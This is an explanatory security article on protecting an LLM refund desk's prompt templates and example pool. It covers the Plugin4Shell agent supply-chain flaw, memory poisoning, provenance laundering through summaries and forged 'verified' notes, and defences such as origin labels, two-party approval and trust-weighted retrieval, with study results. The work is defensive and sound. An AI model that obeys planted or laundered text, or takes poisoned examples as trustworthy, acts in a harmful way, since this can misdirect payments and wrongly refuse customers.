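AIR found the flaw in May and told the companies in June. According to Help Net Security, Claude Code has included a fix since version 2.1.179 and Codex since version 0.146.0. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub replied that its platform already blocks branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR's researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's block protects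 plugins stored on GitHub, but Help Net Security reports that Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow branch and tag names that imitate commit identifiers. Google won't fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, and advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

AIR has a commercial interest here too, since it sells a marketplace and says its customers were not affected. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which is doubtful given the LangSmith flaw disclosed in May. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that Plugin4Shell was a real flaw.

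The refund desk's own hash check would have caught a substitution like this because it tests the text that arrived, regardless of how Git or a library interpreted the request.

### Versions, labels and approvals in prompt registries

Most prompt registries keep old versions and add a movable name that points to one of them. Langfuse and MLflow, two open-source tools for managing LLM applications, number their versions, while LangSmith uses commit hashes. Langfuse calls its movable names labels, and MLflow calls them aliases. If code requests a prompt from Langfuse without specifying a version or label, it gets the version labelled "production".

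| Where the template is kept | Exact version | Movable name | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Commit hash | Tag | Everyone in the workspace with tagging permission, or only named owners |
| Langfuse | Version number | Label | Members with editing rights, or only administrators if the label is protected |
| MLflow | Version number | Alias | Anyone with permission to edit the prompt |
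| The desk's own repository | Git commit | Branch | Anyone allowed to merge changes |

Movable labels make rollback quick. If a new template causes the application to reject valid claims, someone can point the "production" label back at the previous version without redeploying the application. But a careless colleague or someone with a stolen password can change the live prompt just as quickly. Restricting who may move the label reduces this risk, but someone with permission can still point it at a version that nobody has reviewed.

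A version number is also weaker evidence than a hash. The desk can't tell from a template's text that it is version 7, so it has to trust the registry to return the same text each time. If the desk stores its own hash alongside the number, it can check for changes itself.

Keeping the template in the application's repository, as OpenAI now advises, makes approval easier to enforce. Reviewers see the changed lines, and the team can require their approval before the change goes live. A small gap remains if the author can edit the template again after approval. The desk should therefore turn on the GitHub setting that cancels earlier approvals when someone adds a new commit.

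Rollback through a repository is slower because the team has to reverse the change and release the application again. A company that wants the convenience of a registry can have its release process look up the registry's "production" label once, check that the text's hash is on the approved list, and build that text into the application. Moving the label afterwards has no effect until the next release. For faster rollback, the application can also keep the previous approved version and switch back to it.

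### What supply-chain guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists prompt templates loaded from remote sources among its examples of supply-chain attacks in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025. It recommends keeping prompts under version control with peer review, and pinning them by content hash and commit identifier. It also recommends releasing changes gradually, with an automatic rollback if the hash or the application's behaviour changes unexpectedly. The refund desk's lock file handles the pinning, and the desk's tests on past requests could check for changes in behaviour.

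The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published signing guidance that focuses on machine-learning models and the data used to build them. The same techniques work for templates because a signature can cover any file. But a model's signature doesn't cover the prompts that an application sends to it, so a team that applies the guidance only to models leaves its templates unsigned.

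A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. An AI bill of materials adds items such as models and datasets. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also list ordinary files with their hashes, so a team can include its templates and skills. A useful entry for each would give its source, exact version, hash and approval date, and the applications that use it.

Such an inventory is most useful after something has gone wrong. Zenity Labs published hashes of the malicious skill archives, and a company with an inventory could search it for matches instead of examining every computer. The search would find only exact copies, because changing even one space in a skill changes its hash, so the company would also need to search by publisher and skill name.

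### The running costs

Pinning a version keeps out malicious changes but also delays corrections. If a publisher fixes a dangerous flaw and the desk reviews updates once a month, the desk could run the flawed version for another 30 days. It needs a faster route for security fixes, but one that still includes a review, because an attacker can label a malicious update "urgent".

Waiting before adopting new releases is useful because it gives other people time to discover bad ones. A one-week wait would have protected a company from the "paperclip-ai" package, which researchers caught within an hour, but not from the malicious skills, which stayed up for three weeks.

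Reviewing changes to a single template takes a few minutes now and then. A company with 40 outside templates that each change twice a month would have 80 updates to review. At 15 minutes each, that is 20 hours a month, and tired reviewers may start approving changes they haven't read. The company can cut the work by skipping updates it doesn't need. It could compare each pinned version with the newest one every few months, review all the changes together, and use the faster route for security fixes in between.

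A team that signs its templates has to store the secret key safely, replace it when the person responsible leaves, and tell every application to reject it if someone steals it. Services such as Sigstore reduce this work by issuing short-lived certificates tied to a login, although anyone who takes over the login can sign as its owner. For one template in the desk's own repository, a hash and a mandatory code review are probably enough. Signatures are more worthwhile when one team supplies templates to many others, because each recipient can check where a template came from without relying on the server that delivered it.

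The desk must also re-test a pinned template when the model changes. The template's words and hash stay the same, but a new model may apply "escalate" to fewer cases or give more weight to the worked examples. The desk might not know about the change, because a model's name can be a movable tag that the provider points at newer versions. Where the provider offers a fixed version, the desk should record it in the lock file. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the desk will still have to re-test later.

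A re-test after a model change needs more past requests than a test of the partner examples, because a new model is likely to change more decisions in both directions. Suppose 15% of decisions move away from "approve" and 10% move towards it. The approval rate falls by 5 points, as in the earlier example, but the number of requests needed rises from 283 to

n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 784.

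About 196 of those decisions would change. At six minutes each, an expert would need nearly 20 hours to read them all. The desk could instead read a random sample and every case where the new model approved a claim that staff had refused.

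## Recording where an example came from, and withdrawing it

A lock file works well for a template that changes a few times a year. But an example pool grows whenever staff, partners or the refund desk's own software save another case, so each example needs its own record. With good records, the desk can limit what an outside example may influence. It can also find and remove a bad example, along with anything the software has made from it.

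### What the record contains

Take the partner's kettle example from earlier, which refuses a return after 20 days although the retailer allows 30. Its record might look like this, with invented values and a shortened hash:

```
id:        partner-031
origin:    partner
author:    partner account 118
channel:   partner upload service
time:      3 August, 10:42
parents:   none
approver:  staff member 27, 5 August
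sha256:    b07e5c...
```

The record needs separate fields for the author and the channel because one firm may send some cases through the upload service and others by email. The parents field lists the items the desk's software used to make this one. It is empty for an original case, and for a summary of 40 cases it lists all 40. If an approval was a mistake, the desk can use the approver's name to find that person's other approvals and recheck them. The hash identifies the exact text that the record describes.

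*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record for each of an agent's memories. The record holds the memory's content, source, trust level, change history and risk labels, plus a flag if the memory derives from outside material. The platform maintains every field except the content, so a model that rewrites a memory can't change its recorded source.

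### Setting the label from the channel

The service that stores an example should set the example's origin label. When a partner's software connects, the service checks its certificate or login and labels everything that arrives over that connection "partner", even if the submitted text begins "verified by the refund team".

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) tested planted memories that carried forged notes such as "[Finance-verified]". With no defence, 22.2% of these attacks succeeded, and 12.9% succeeded when a language model judged the memories by their text. None succeeded when the system relied on labels based on the channel each memory came through.

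A better judge can't fully close that gap. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit for any system that sees only text. Let p<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

p<sub>L</sub> − p<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(P<sub>L</sub>, P<sub>A</sub>),

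where P<sub>L</sub> and P<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of what the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If a partner writes a false case exactly as an honest firm would write a true one, the distance is 0 and the system must accept both equally often.

Labels are reliable only if permissions limit who can set them. Partners should be able to add examples only to a waiting area, and should not be able to set labels or edit existing entries. Staff who approve an example move it into the live pool with its original label. A correction becomes a new entry with the old one as its parent. The desk's software should save cases through the same service, because a program that can write directly to the database can set any label.

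Staff can also cause a case to be mislabelled by accident. If someone pastes a case from a partner's email into the staff form, the service will label it "staff". The form can include a question about where the case came from, but the desk then has to rely on the answer.

### How outside text loses its label

Laundering makes untrusted text appear to come from a trusted source. Louck describes three ways this can happen to an agent's memory, and all three could happen at the refund desk.

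In self-summary, the software rewrites outside text and saves the result with itself listed as the source. For example, a nightly job might condense recent cases into short notes for later prompts. The partner's kettle case could become "The desk refuses returns after 14 days", with no mention of the partner.

A trusted tool can also return text written by outsiders. The desk trusts its order system, but a partner can type a comment on an order. When the software looks up the order, it receives the comment as part of a trusted reply.

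In manufactured agreement, the partner submits the same wrong decision from three accounts. These would count as three votes under a rule that accepts any claim with several supporting entries.

Summaries already cause this problem in widely used coding agents. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code and Codex replace the earlier part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, the summary went in as a user message. Some security tools base what an agent may do on the user's latest message, so they would treat the summary as the user's own words.

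Fei and colleagues tested the consequences using a rent payment. The user had named the account to pay, but a planted notice gave a different one. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one permission-writing model and 59% with another, compared with 0% for permissions derived from the user's own words.

Laundering can be widespread even when few attacks succeed. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, memories summarised by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, led to successful attacks in only 8.3% of cases. But 99% of the summaries presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something similar. A developer who counted only successful attacks would think these memories were mostly safe.

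### Louck's construction

Louck orders labels from untrusted, through the agent's own work, to trusted. An item y made from sources x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>k</sub> can have no higher label than the least trusted of them:

label(y) ≤ min(label(x<sub>1</sub>), …, label(x<sub>k</sub>)).

The nightly note about returns would therefore stay untrusted, however official it sounded. Louck's system can't inspect a tool's internal workings, so it also treats a tool's output as untrusted if anything passed to the tool was untrusted.

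The order comment shows a gap in that last rule. The software passes the tool only a trusted order number, but the partner's text is already in the tool's database. Fei and colleagues' approach fits this case better because it sets trust for each field. The desk could trust the delivery date in the order system's reply and label the comment "partner".

Before an agent takes a serious action, such as a payment, Louck's system checks whether an untrusted item supplied the key value, such as the account number. If so, the action needs approval from two independent trusted parties, for example the company's supplier register and the bank. They must have separate identities and administrators and no shared data source. Without both approvals, the user can authorise that exact action once. Extra copies of an untrusted claim never count as approval.

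Louck supports the design with three theorems:

1. A system that decides by an item's text, or by a record of its sources that rewriting can break, is open to laundering.
2. Without an origin label set when the item is stored, an untrusted item can cause a serious action.
3. With such labels and the two-party rule, it can't do so unless the two parties or the user approve.

Louck proved the theorems with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps in a simplified system. For the first theorem, it found a three-step attack: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it. For the third, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states of a system with only three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends this result to larger systems with a further argument, part of which he made by hand. The second theorem shows that his own design fails without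 the labels, but leaves open whether a different design could succeed without them.

He then tested five approaches on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on the text | 0% | 68% |
| Record of each item's sources | 0% | 47% |
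| Controls within a single session | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's system | 0% | 0% |

Louck's system blocked all 192 attempts by each laundering route, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2%. It allowed every legitimate action that had two independent approvals and asked the user about the others. In a related test, removing the two-party rule kept successful attacks at zero but cut useful work from 96% to 77%.

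The comparison probably makes the older defences look worse than they are. Louck designed the benchmark and reduced each rival to a fixed rule. His trust-score rule approves an action if any supporting item looks harmless, so it lets through every laundered attack. In a smaller test on three models, he used a real language model as the judge. At a setting that allowed every legitimate action, it let through 25.9% of laundered attacks. The only setting that stopped all the attacks also blocked every legitimate action. The single-session controls were designed for systems whose stored memory is clean, so this problem is outside their scope.

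Louck's own 0% is partly true by definition, because his system refuses any serious action that depends on an untrusted label. His test with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, is more informative because it shows whether labels survive in real software. He kept the labels in a separate record. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without his system and in none with it.

Louck also rebuilt the MemoryGraft attack. Srivastava and He had measured only how often an agent retrieved the planted records. In Louck's version, undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 41% of runs, and his system blocked every attempt. The 41% result is better evidence than retrieval rates that planted records change behaviour, although Louck adapted the attack to his own scenarios.

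All these results depend on correct labels and independent approvers. When an attacker controlled two independent approvers, 67% of attacks succeeded. Attacks using two approvers that shared a data source succeeded just as often against a simple count of approvals, but Louck's system caught them by checking for shared sources.

Louck's system controls actions but not answers, which is its most important limit for worked examples. He reports that planted memories still skewed answers under every defence he tested, including his own. A bad refund example does most of its damage by skewing answers. If the kettle case leads the model to refuse a valid claim, the system has no payment to block or account number to check. The desk can still use the origin label when it ranks examples for retrieval.

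### The non-amplification firewall

Xu and colleagues proposed a similar system, called a non-amplification firewall, in July 2026, about a month after Louck's. It also gives an item no more authority than its least trusted source, but it applies the rule to each claim within the item. Suppose a note combines "returns within 30 days" from the retailer's policy with "cracked lids don't qualify" from a partner. Louck's rule would make the whole note untrusted, while Xu and colleagues' rule would make only the claim about lids untrusted. This keeps more of the note usable, provided the software can tell which source supports which claim. If it can't, it treats the claim as coming from the least trusted of the possible sources.

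The firewall has six trust levels and requires more trust for riskier actions. Outside text is enough to support reading a file, but a purchase or password change needs a recorded confirmation from the user that covers the same person, target and type of action. Louck's two-party rule doesn't need a user, so it suits automated work. Xu and colleagues' version is easier to set up where two independent sources don't exist.

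When Qwen2.5-14B summarised the memories, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of 30 invented cases without a defence and in none with the firewall, which also allowed all 12 legitimate actions. The samples are small, but the tests of simpler alternatives are useful. When the summary named its source but nothing enforced the label, attacks on a Qwen2.5-3B agent succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries. Filtering by source after an ordinary summary made no difference because the summary had already dropped the source. So marking an example as the partner's in the prompt can't replace a rule enforced by the software.

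Xu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the records. When 20% of the provenance data was missing, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. False records did more harm. 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% succeeded when 10% of risk labels were set too low.

Neither study covers an arrangement quite like the refund desk's, where the pool contains examples from staff, several partners and the desk's own software. Xu and colleagues exclude memory shared between separate customers, and Louck excludes memory shared between agents.

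The least-trust rule also causes trouble when outputs are added to the pool as new examples. Suppose the desk saves each new decision as an example and records the four examples in the prompt as its parents. If 5% of the pool came from partners and the software chose examples at random, about 19% of new cases would have a partner parent and so inherit its label (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). If the next pool consisted only of these new cases, the figure would rise to 56%, and one round later to 96%. The real spread would be slower because old staff cases stay in the pool, but eventually almost every case would carry the label, and it would be of little use to the desk.

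The desk can slow this by having staff decide some cases without seeing the model's draft. Those decisions don't derive from the examples, so the service can correctly label them "staff". When someone just quickly clicks "approve" under the model's draft, the decision isn't independent and the label shouldn't change.

### Signed examples

Srivastava and He proposed, but did not test, having an agent sign records of its own work. This should stop someone from planting ready-made records, as long as no code the agent runs can reach the signing key. It wouldn't help if the agent had learned a bad procedure from a poisoned document. The agent in their study saves a record whenever a task appears to succeed, so it would sign the attacker's procedure as its own experience, and the signature would be valid.

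Fei and colleagues avoid this by authenticating text when it arrives. Their system attaches a cryptographic tag to the user's words and carries them unchanged through compaction. A summary gets no tag because it is new text. The system also checks that the tagged messages are complete and in order, so an attacker can't replay an old request or hide a later cancellation. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker action succeeded. The desk could tag each partner case on arrival and leave anything its software writes from that case untagged.

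In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) tested signed records for documents that a government question-answering system retrieves. Each record holds the document's hash, source, trust level, time and signature, and the system rejects documents that fail the check. The full version also compares each new document's content with what is already in the store. The test used 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions.

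| Attacker | No defence | Signed records only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Attacker with a valid key who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

A partner is like the insider in this table because it has a valid account and could sign every case it submits. A signature on the kettle example would prove only that partner account 118 sent it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about C2PA, the standard for signed media records that inspired Patil's design.

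The full version's content checks depend on a clean store. When 5% of the documents were already poisoned, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% were, 12.9% succeeded. The checks look for new documents that cover a familiar topic but disagree with official sources, a pattern that a real policy change would also fit. Patil also simulated the signatures with a single shared key, so the experiment doesn't show how well separate publishers would manage their own keys.

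Insiders were most successful when they edited documents already in the store. After Patil changed one number in each of 20 passages, such as a date from 1788 to 1789, 17.5% of attacks got past the full version. He suggests storing a hash of each approved document. The desk should keep its hashes in a log that the pool's editors can add to but not rewrite.

Patil estimates that these checks take 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, or about 6 seconds and 0.4 megabytes for the desk's 1,000 examples.

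### Logging every prompt

To withdraw an example, the desk has to know which decisions it could have affected. It therefore needs a log entry for every prompt:

```
request:   88214, 12 September, 14:05
model:     exact version
template:  9c41d2...
examples:  staff-212 (41aa...), partner-031 (b07e...),
           staff-640 (e913...), staff-077 (5cd0...)
answer:    refuse
```

The log entry lists the examples in the order they appeared in the prompt, since order can affect the answer. It records identifiers and hashes instead of the full text, which saves space and keeps customers' details out of the log. To rebuild a prompt, the desk must also keep the original request and old versions of its examples, templates and policy passages.

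The program that retrieves the examples has to record where they came from, because many monitoring tools record only the tool calls that a model makes. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks in which a planted memory makes an agent send data to an outsider. When the agent could get the planted instruction only by calling a memory tool, the log showed a lookup before the send in all 289 successful attacks. When the surrounding software fetched the text and put it in the prompt, the log showed no lookup.

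In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks of the first type and none of the 57 of the second type. It missed the second type because the agent in that setup had no memory tool to call. The refund desk also retrieves its examples before the model runs, so a log of the model's tool calls would not include partner-031. Leong notes that standard monitoring formats can already record retrieval as a separate event, which would capture the missing retrieval.

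Even a complete log is a poor basis for detecting attacks, because harmless agents also look things up before sending messages. Leong's detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks. Leong recommended the method as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has since withdrawn that advice.

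### Tracing a bad answer to an example

Suppose the customer from request 88214 complains that the desk refused to take back an unopened kettle after 20 days. The log lists four examples that might have caused the refusal.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, lists several methods for this step. Some trace a poisoned answer to particular documents, some find the corrupted characters, and some examine the model's internal state. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes RAGForensics, which searches repeatedly for poisoned texts after someone detects an attack. These methods are mainly for documents that supply facts. They may work less well on a worked example, which can change a decision without any of its wording appearing in the answer. The desk also can't examine the internal state of a hosted model.

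With only four examples, a direct experiment is practical. The desk runs the request repeatedly, swaps out one example at a time and compares the results:

effect of example i = refusal rate with all four − refusal rate with i replaced.

Replacing an example with a neutral staff case is better than deleting it, because deletion also changes the prompt's length and layout. Suppose the model refuses in 18 of 20 runs with the four original examples, and in 2 of 20 after the desk replaces partner-031, the kettle example. If the desk replaces any one of the others instead, the model still refuses in at least 17 runs. The kettle example is then the likely cause of the refusals, and a check against the returns policy confirms that it is wrong.

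This test can miss a pair of bad examples if either one alone is enough to produce the refusal. The desk can catch such pairs by testing all 16 combinations of original and replacement examples. At 20 runs each, that takes 320 model calls, which is reasonable for a serious complaint. A prompt with 20 examples would have more than a million combinations, so the desk would have to test the examples in groups.

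### Withdrawing the kettle example

The desk should block partner-031 as soon as it comes under suspicion and finish the investigation afterwards. The desk moves the text and record somewhere investigators can reach but the retrieval program can't.

It then looks for everything made from the example, including items made from those items:

```
bad = {partner-031}
repeat:
    add every item that has a parent in bad
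until nothing new is added
```

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) shows why this search matters. The system it studied answers questions about building rules, and when it takes in a document, it writes short descriptions of the things the document mentions and how they relate. A filter based on approved hashes kept text taken directly from unapproved documents out of the prompt, but it didn't cover the descriptions. In a test with an unapproved amendment, the amendment's wording still reached the prompt in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and every attack that beat the filter did so through the descriptions.

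Suppose the search at the refund desk finds nine saved decisions and one nightly note that condensed 40 cases. The nine decisions had partner-031 in their prompts, but that example may not have affected them. Staff can decide them again in 54 minutes, at six minutes each, and return them to the pool as staff examples. The desk should delete the note and write a new one from the other 39 cases. If a model edited the mistake out of the old note instead, the new version would still derive from the bad example.

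Copies may also remain in caches, which store earlier results for reuse. A cached refusal based on the withdrawn example could still go to the next customer with a similar kettle. The desk can prevent this by including a version number for the pool in the key for every cached answer. When the desk withdraws an example, the number changes and the software stops finding the old answers. The desk also has to remove the example's vector from the search index and check any copies of the pool that other teams use. Backups need a list of withdrawn items, or restoring a backup would bring the example back.

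Removing the example doesn't correct the decisions it has already affected. Suppose 140 logged prompts contained partner-031 or something made from it, and 60 of them ended in a refusal. Staff would need six hours to review those 60, and would then have to contact the customers the desk had wrongly refused.

The record also helps identify other examples that need checking. Partner account 118 may have submitted more cases based on the same 14-day rule. If staff member 27 approved partner-031 using an outdated policy page, other approvals from that week could be wrong too, including approvals of staff examples.

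Finally, the desk reruns the customer's request and other requests that used to retrieve partner-031. The next most similar case now takes its place, and it may also be wrong. If the partner has a live feed, it may send the kettle case again. Blocking the old hash would stop only an exact copy, so the desk should also compare new submissions with withdrawn examples by similarity.

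## Filtering, ranking or capping untrusted examples at retrieval

If every example has an origin label, the refund desk can consider who supplied each one when choosing four for a prompt. It could leave partner examples out, lower their scores, or limit how many of the four places they can take. It could also run the model on separate groups of examples and decide by a vote among the resulting answers. Only voting works without labels, so an example with a laundered label gets past the other three rules.

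Suppose a customer complains about a cracked lid, and a partner has written three examples to match such complaints, each with the wrong decision. The partner's examples have cosine similarities to the request of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85, while the four closest staff examples score 0.55, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50.

| Rule | Result for the cracked-lid request |
|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 3 partner examples, 1 staff example |
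| Exclude partner examples | 4 staff examples |
| Lower partner scores a little | 3 partner examples, 1 staff example |
| Lower partner scores a lot | 4 staff examples |
| Allow at most one partner example | 1 partner example, 3 staff examples |
| Vote over five groups of one example | 3 votes from partner examples, 2 from staff examples |

Planted records made up 47.9% of the records retrieved in the MemoryGraft experiment, so a prompt could realistically contain mostly bad examples.

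### Excluding untrusted examples

An exclusion rule makes the search skip every example with a partner label. The software has to apply the rule before it picks the top four examples. If it removes the partner examples afterwards, the cracked-lid prompt will contain only one example.

Filtering excludes a partner's bad example, however closely it matches the request. But the desk also loses legitimate partner examples, which may be the only ones that cover a partner's unusual goods.

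An application can also exclude items whose content hashes are not on an approved list. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis from November 2026, tested such a filter on 150 questions about UK building standards. Without a defence, five poisoned passages per question produced the attacker's value in 33 answers. An attack on the graph, which holds the system's own descriptions of its documents, succeeded on 22 questions.

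The filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on a clean store, though only by a margin of 0.36 points. A variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points.

The earlier test with an unapproved amendment showed that the filter did not cover the descriptions. The amendment's wording still reached the model through them, so accuracy did not measurably fall on the questions that depended on that wording.

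The refund desk can look for similar gaps with a harmless test. It puts an invented product code in one partner example, lets its software process the pool as usual, then turns on the exclusion rule and searches the finished prompts for the code. If the code appears, it probably came through a nightly note or something else the software made from the example.

The thesis also tested a checker that compared each answer with the evidence it cited. Every defence that included this checker refused 69% to 80% of poisoned queries, and accuracy on clean queries fell by up to 74 points. A low attack success rate can therefore simply reflect a system that refuses most queries. The refund desk could get a similar result by escalating almost every claim, so it should record its escalation rate alongside any attack success rate.

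### False memories in the Aegis experiment

An application can add trust to the score that ranks retrieved items instead of excluding untrusted ones. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system for agents. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which builds Aegis.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 past chat sessions. Aegis stored each exchange as a separate memory and retrieved 15 for each question. Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those memories alone, or say that they didn't contain the answer. Its accuracy was 85.0% on a sample of 120 questions with a clean store.

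For each question, Karunanidhi then had another model write a false answer and three short chats that stated it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and a false memory put the number at 15. The chats reused the question's key words but contained no instructions, and Karunanidhi did not tune them against the search. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store.

Aegis screens every memory before storing it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other sensitive data, matches known injection patterns and, in some cases, uses a language model to judge the memory. The best version caught 83.2% of a set of instructions hidden in content that agents read, but the screening rejected none of the 360 false memories. The best version also wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless text full of suspicious words. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that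 rate is for a version without the language model, which caught 62.0% of the hidden instructions.

| Store and ranking | Accuracy | Share of retrieved memories that were false | Questions with a false memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, trust ignored | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, default trust weight | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, higher trust weight | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

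A share of 20% means three of the 15 places went to false memories, so nearly all the false memories were retrieved. The refund desk's prompt has only four places for examples, and three bad ones would fill most of them. The desk can't safely dilute them by retrieving more examples, either, because accuracy on a clean store fell from 74.2% with 15 memories to 61.3% with 50 on questions that combined several sessions.

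The default trust weight had no measurable effect, with a net gain of two correct answers out of 120. The higher weight raised accuracy to 47.5%, which is 56% of the clean accuracy. With only 120 questions, the true accuracy at the higher weight could be about 9 points higher or lower.

### The margin an untrusted item must beat

Aegis's score is a weighted sum. Leaving out smaller terms, such as a memory's age, it is

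score = w<sub>s</sub> × similarity + w<sub>t</sub> × trust,

where w<sub>s</sub> is the similarity weight and w<sub>t</sub> the trust weight. Aegis gives ordinary conversation a trust value of 0.7 and anything from an untrusted channel a value of 0, so the trust gap is 0.7. An untrusted item with similarity s<sub>u</sub> outranks a trusted one with similarity s<sub>t</sub> when

w<sub>s</sub>s<sub>u</sub> > w<sub>s</sub>s<sub>t</sub> + 0.7w<sub>t</sub>,

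which rearranges to

s<sub>u</sub> − s<sub>t</sub> > 0.7w<sub>t</sub> / w<sub>s</sub>.

The right-hand side is the margin, the extra similarity an untrusted item needs to outrank a trusted one. It is 0.175 at the default weights (w<sub>t</sub> = 0.15, w<sub>s</sub> = 0.60) and 0.544 at the higher trust weight (w<sub>t</sub> = 0.35, w<sub>s</sub> = 0.45). The false memories were more similar to the question than the genuine evidence by 0.32, which is between the two margins. This explains why the default trust weight failed and the higher one helped.

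The same weights give these scores at the refund desk, if staff examples have a trust value of 0.7 and partner examples a value of 0:

| Example | Similarity | Score at default weights | Score at higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, correct | 0.55 | 0.435 | 0.4925 |
| Partner, wrong | 0.87 | 0.522 | 0.3915 |

Now suppose an honest partner's example describes the same product and fault as the request, with a similarity of 0.95. The best staff example, about a different product, has a similarity of 0.50. At the higher trust weight, the partner example scores 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275 and the staff example scores 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.470, so the less relevant staff example ranks higher.

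At this weight, even a perfect match from a partner ranks below any staff example with a similarity above 0.456. One such staff example keeps the partner example out of first place only, although Karunanidhi concludes that one trusted memory above roughly this level makes it impossible for an untrusted one to rank. Four staff examples have to outscore a partner example to keep it out of a four-example prompt. In the Aegis test, false memories still took 8.8% of the places at the higher weight. In a pool with 950 staff examples, though, four will often be similar enough to the query to keep partner examples out, so the weight acts much like an exclusion rule.

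### When the needed evidence is untrusted

In the main experiment, every untrusted memory was false, so the label revealed which memories were false. Karunanidhi therefore built another store in which 18.7% of the memories were harmless but labelled untrusted. The higher weight raised accuracy on this poisoned store from 31.7% to 70.0%. That result overstates the weight's benefit, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions.

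Another store contained no false memories, but the exchanges that held the answers were labeled untrusted. With trust ignored, accuracy was 85.8%. At the higher weight, it fell to 4.2% (5 of 120) because the search returned no memories containing the needed evidence. The model said it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers. By the same arithmetic, an application that received a tenth of its evidence through untrusted channels would fail to answer about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

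Karunanidhi argues that no trust weight is usable in these conditions, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two settings. With w<sub>t</sub> at 0.25 and w<sub>s</sub> at 0.50, the margin would be 0.35. That would exclude the false memories in this test and still admit the honest partner example, which is 0.45 closer than the competing staff example. But the partner who wrote the bad examples could exceed that margin by copying the wording of typical complaints more closely. Similarity doesn't distinguish an honest match from a deliberate imitation, so any margin that admits honest partner examples can also admit imitations.

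Aegis stored facts, so applying these results to worked examples is an inference. The ranking arithmetic still applies because it depends only on similarity and trust, but the effect on answers may differ. The desk would probably lose far less than 82 points by excluding partner examples, because many staff examples can show how to judge a cracked lid, whereas a question about playlists depends on a particular memory. Karunanidhi also tested only one memory system, one embedding model and one model that wrote the answers. The company's interest in Aegis is less of a concern here than usual because the findings reflect badly on its product.

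### Capping the number of untrusted examples

Karunanidhi proposes using the label to limit how many places untrusted items can take, but has not built or tested such a limit. At the refund desk, it might allow at most one partner example in four:

```
chosen = []
for each example, from most to least similar:
    if it is from a partner and chosen already has one: skip it
    add it to chosen
    stop when chosen has 4 examples
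```

The software ranks examples by similarity alone, so the legitimate partner example at 0.95 ranks first and is included. If the partner's three bad examples match the request, the software includes the one at 0.87 and skips the other two, however similar they are. The limit has to cover all partners together, because a firm with three accounts could otherwise take three places.

Karunanidhi expects that a cap can't completely exclude genuine evidence. That may hold when the evidence competes only with trusted items, but honest and bad partner examples compete for the same untrusted place, and the closer match takes it. In the Aegis test, a false memory ranked first for every question when the system ignored trust. With a cap of one, a false memory would have taken the untrusted place every time, excluding any genuine evidence with the same label. A higher cap would leave room for more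 honest partner examples, but also for more bad ones.

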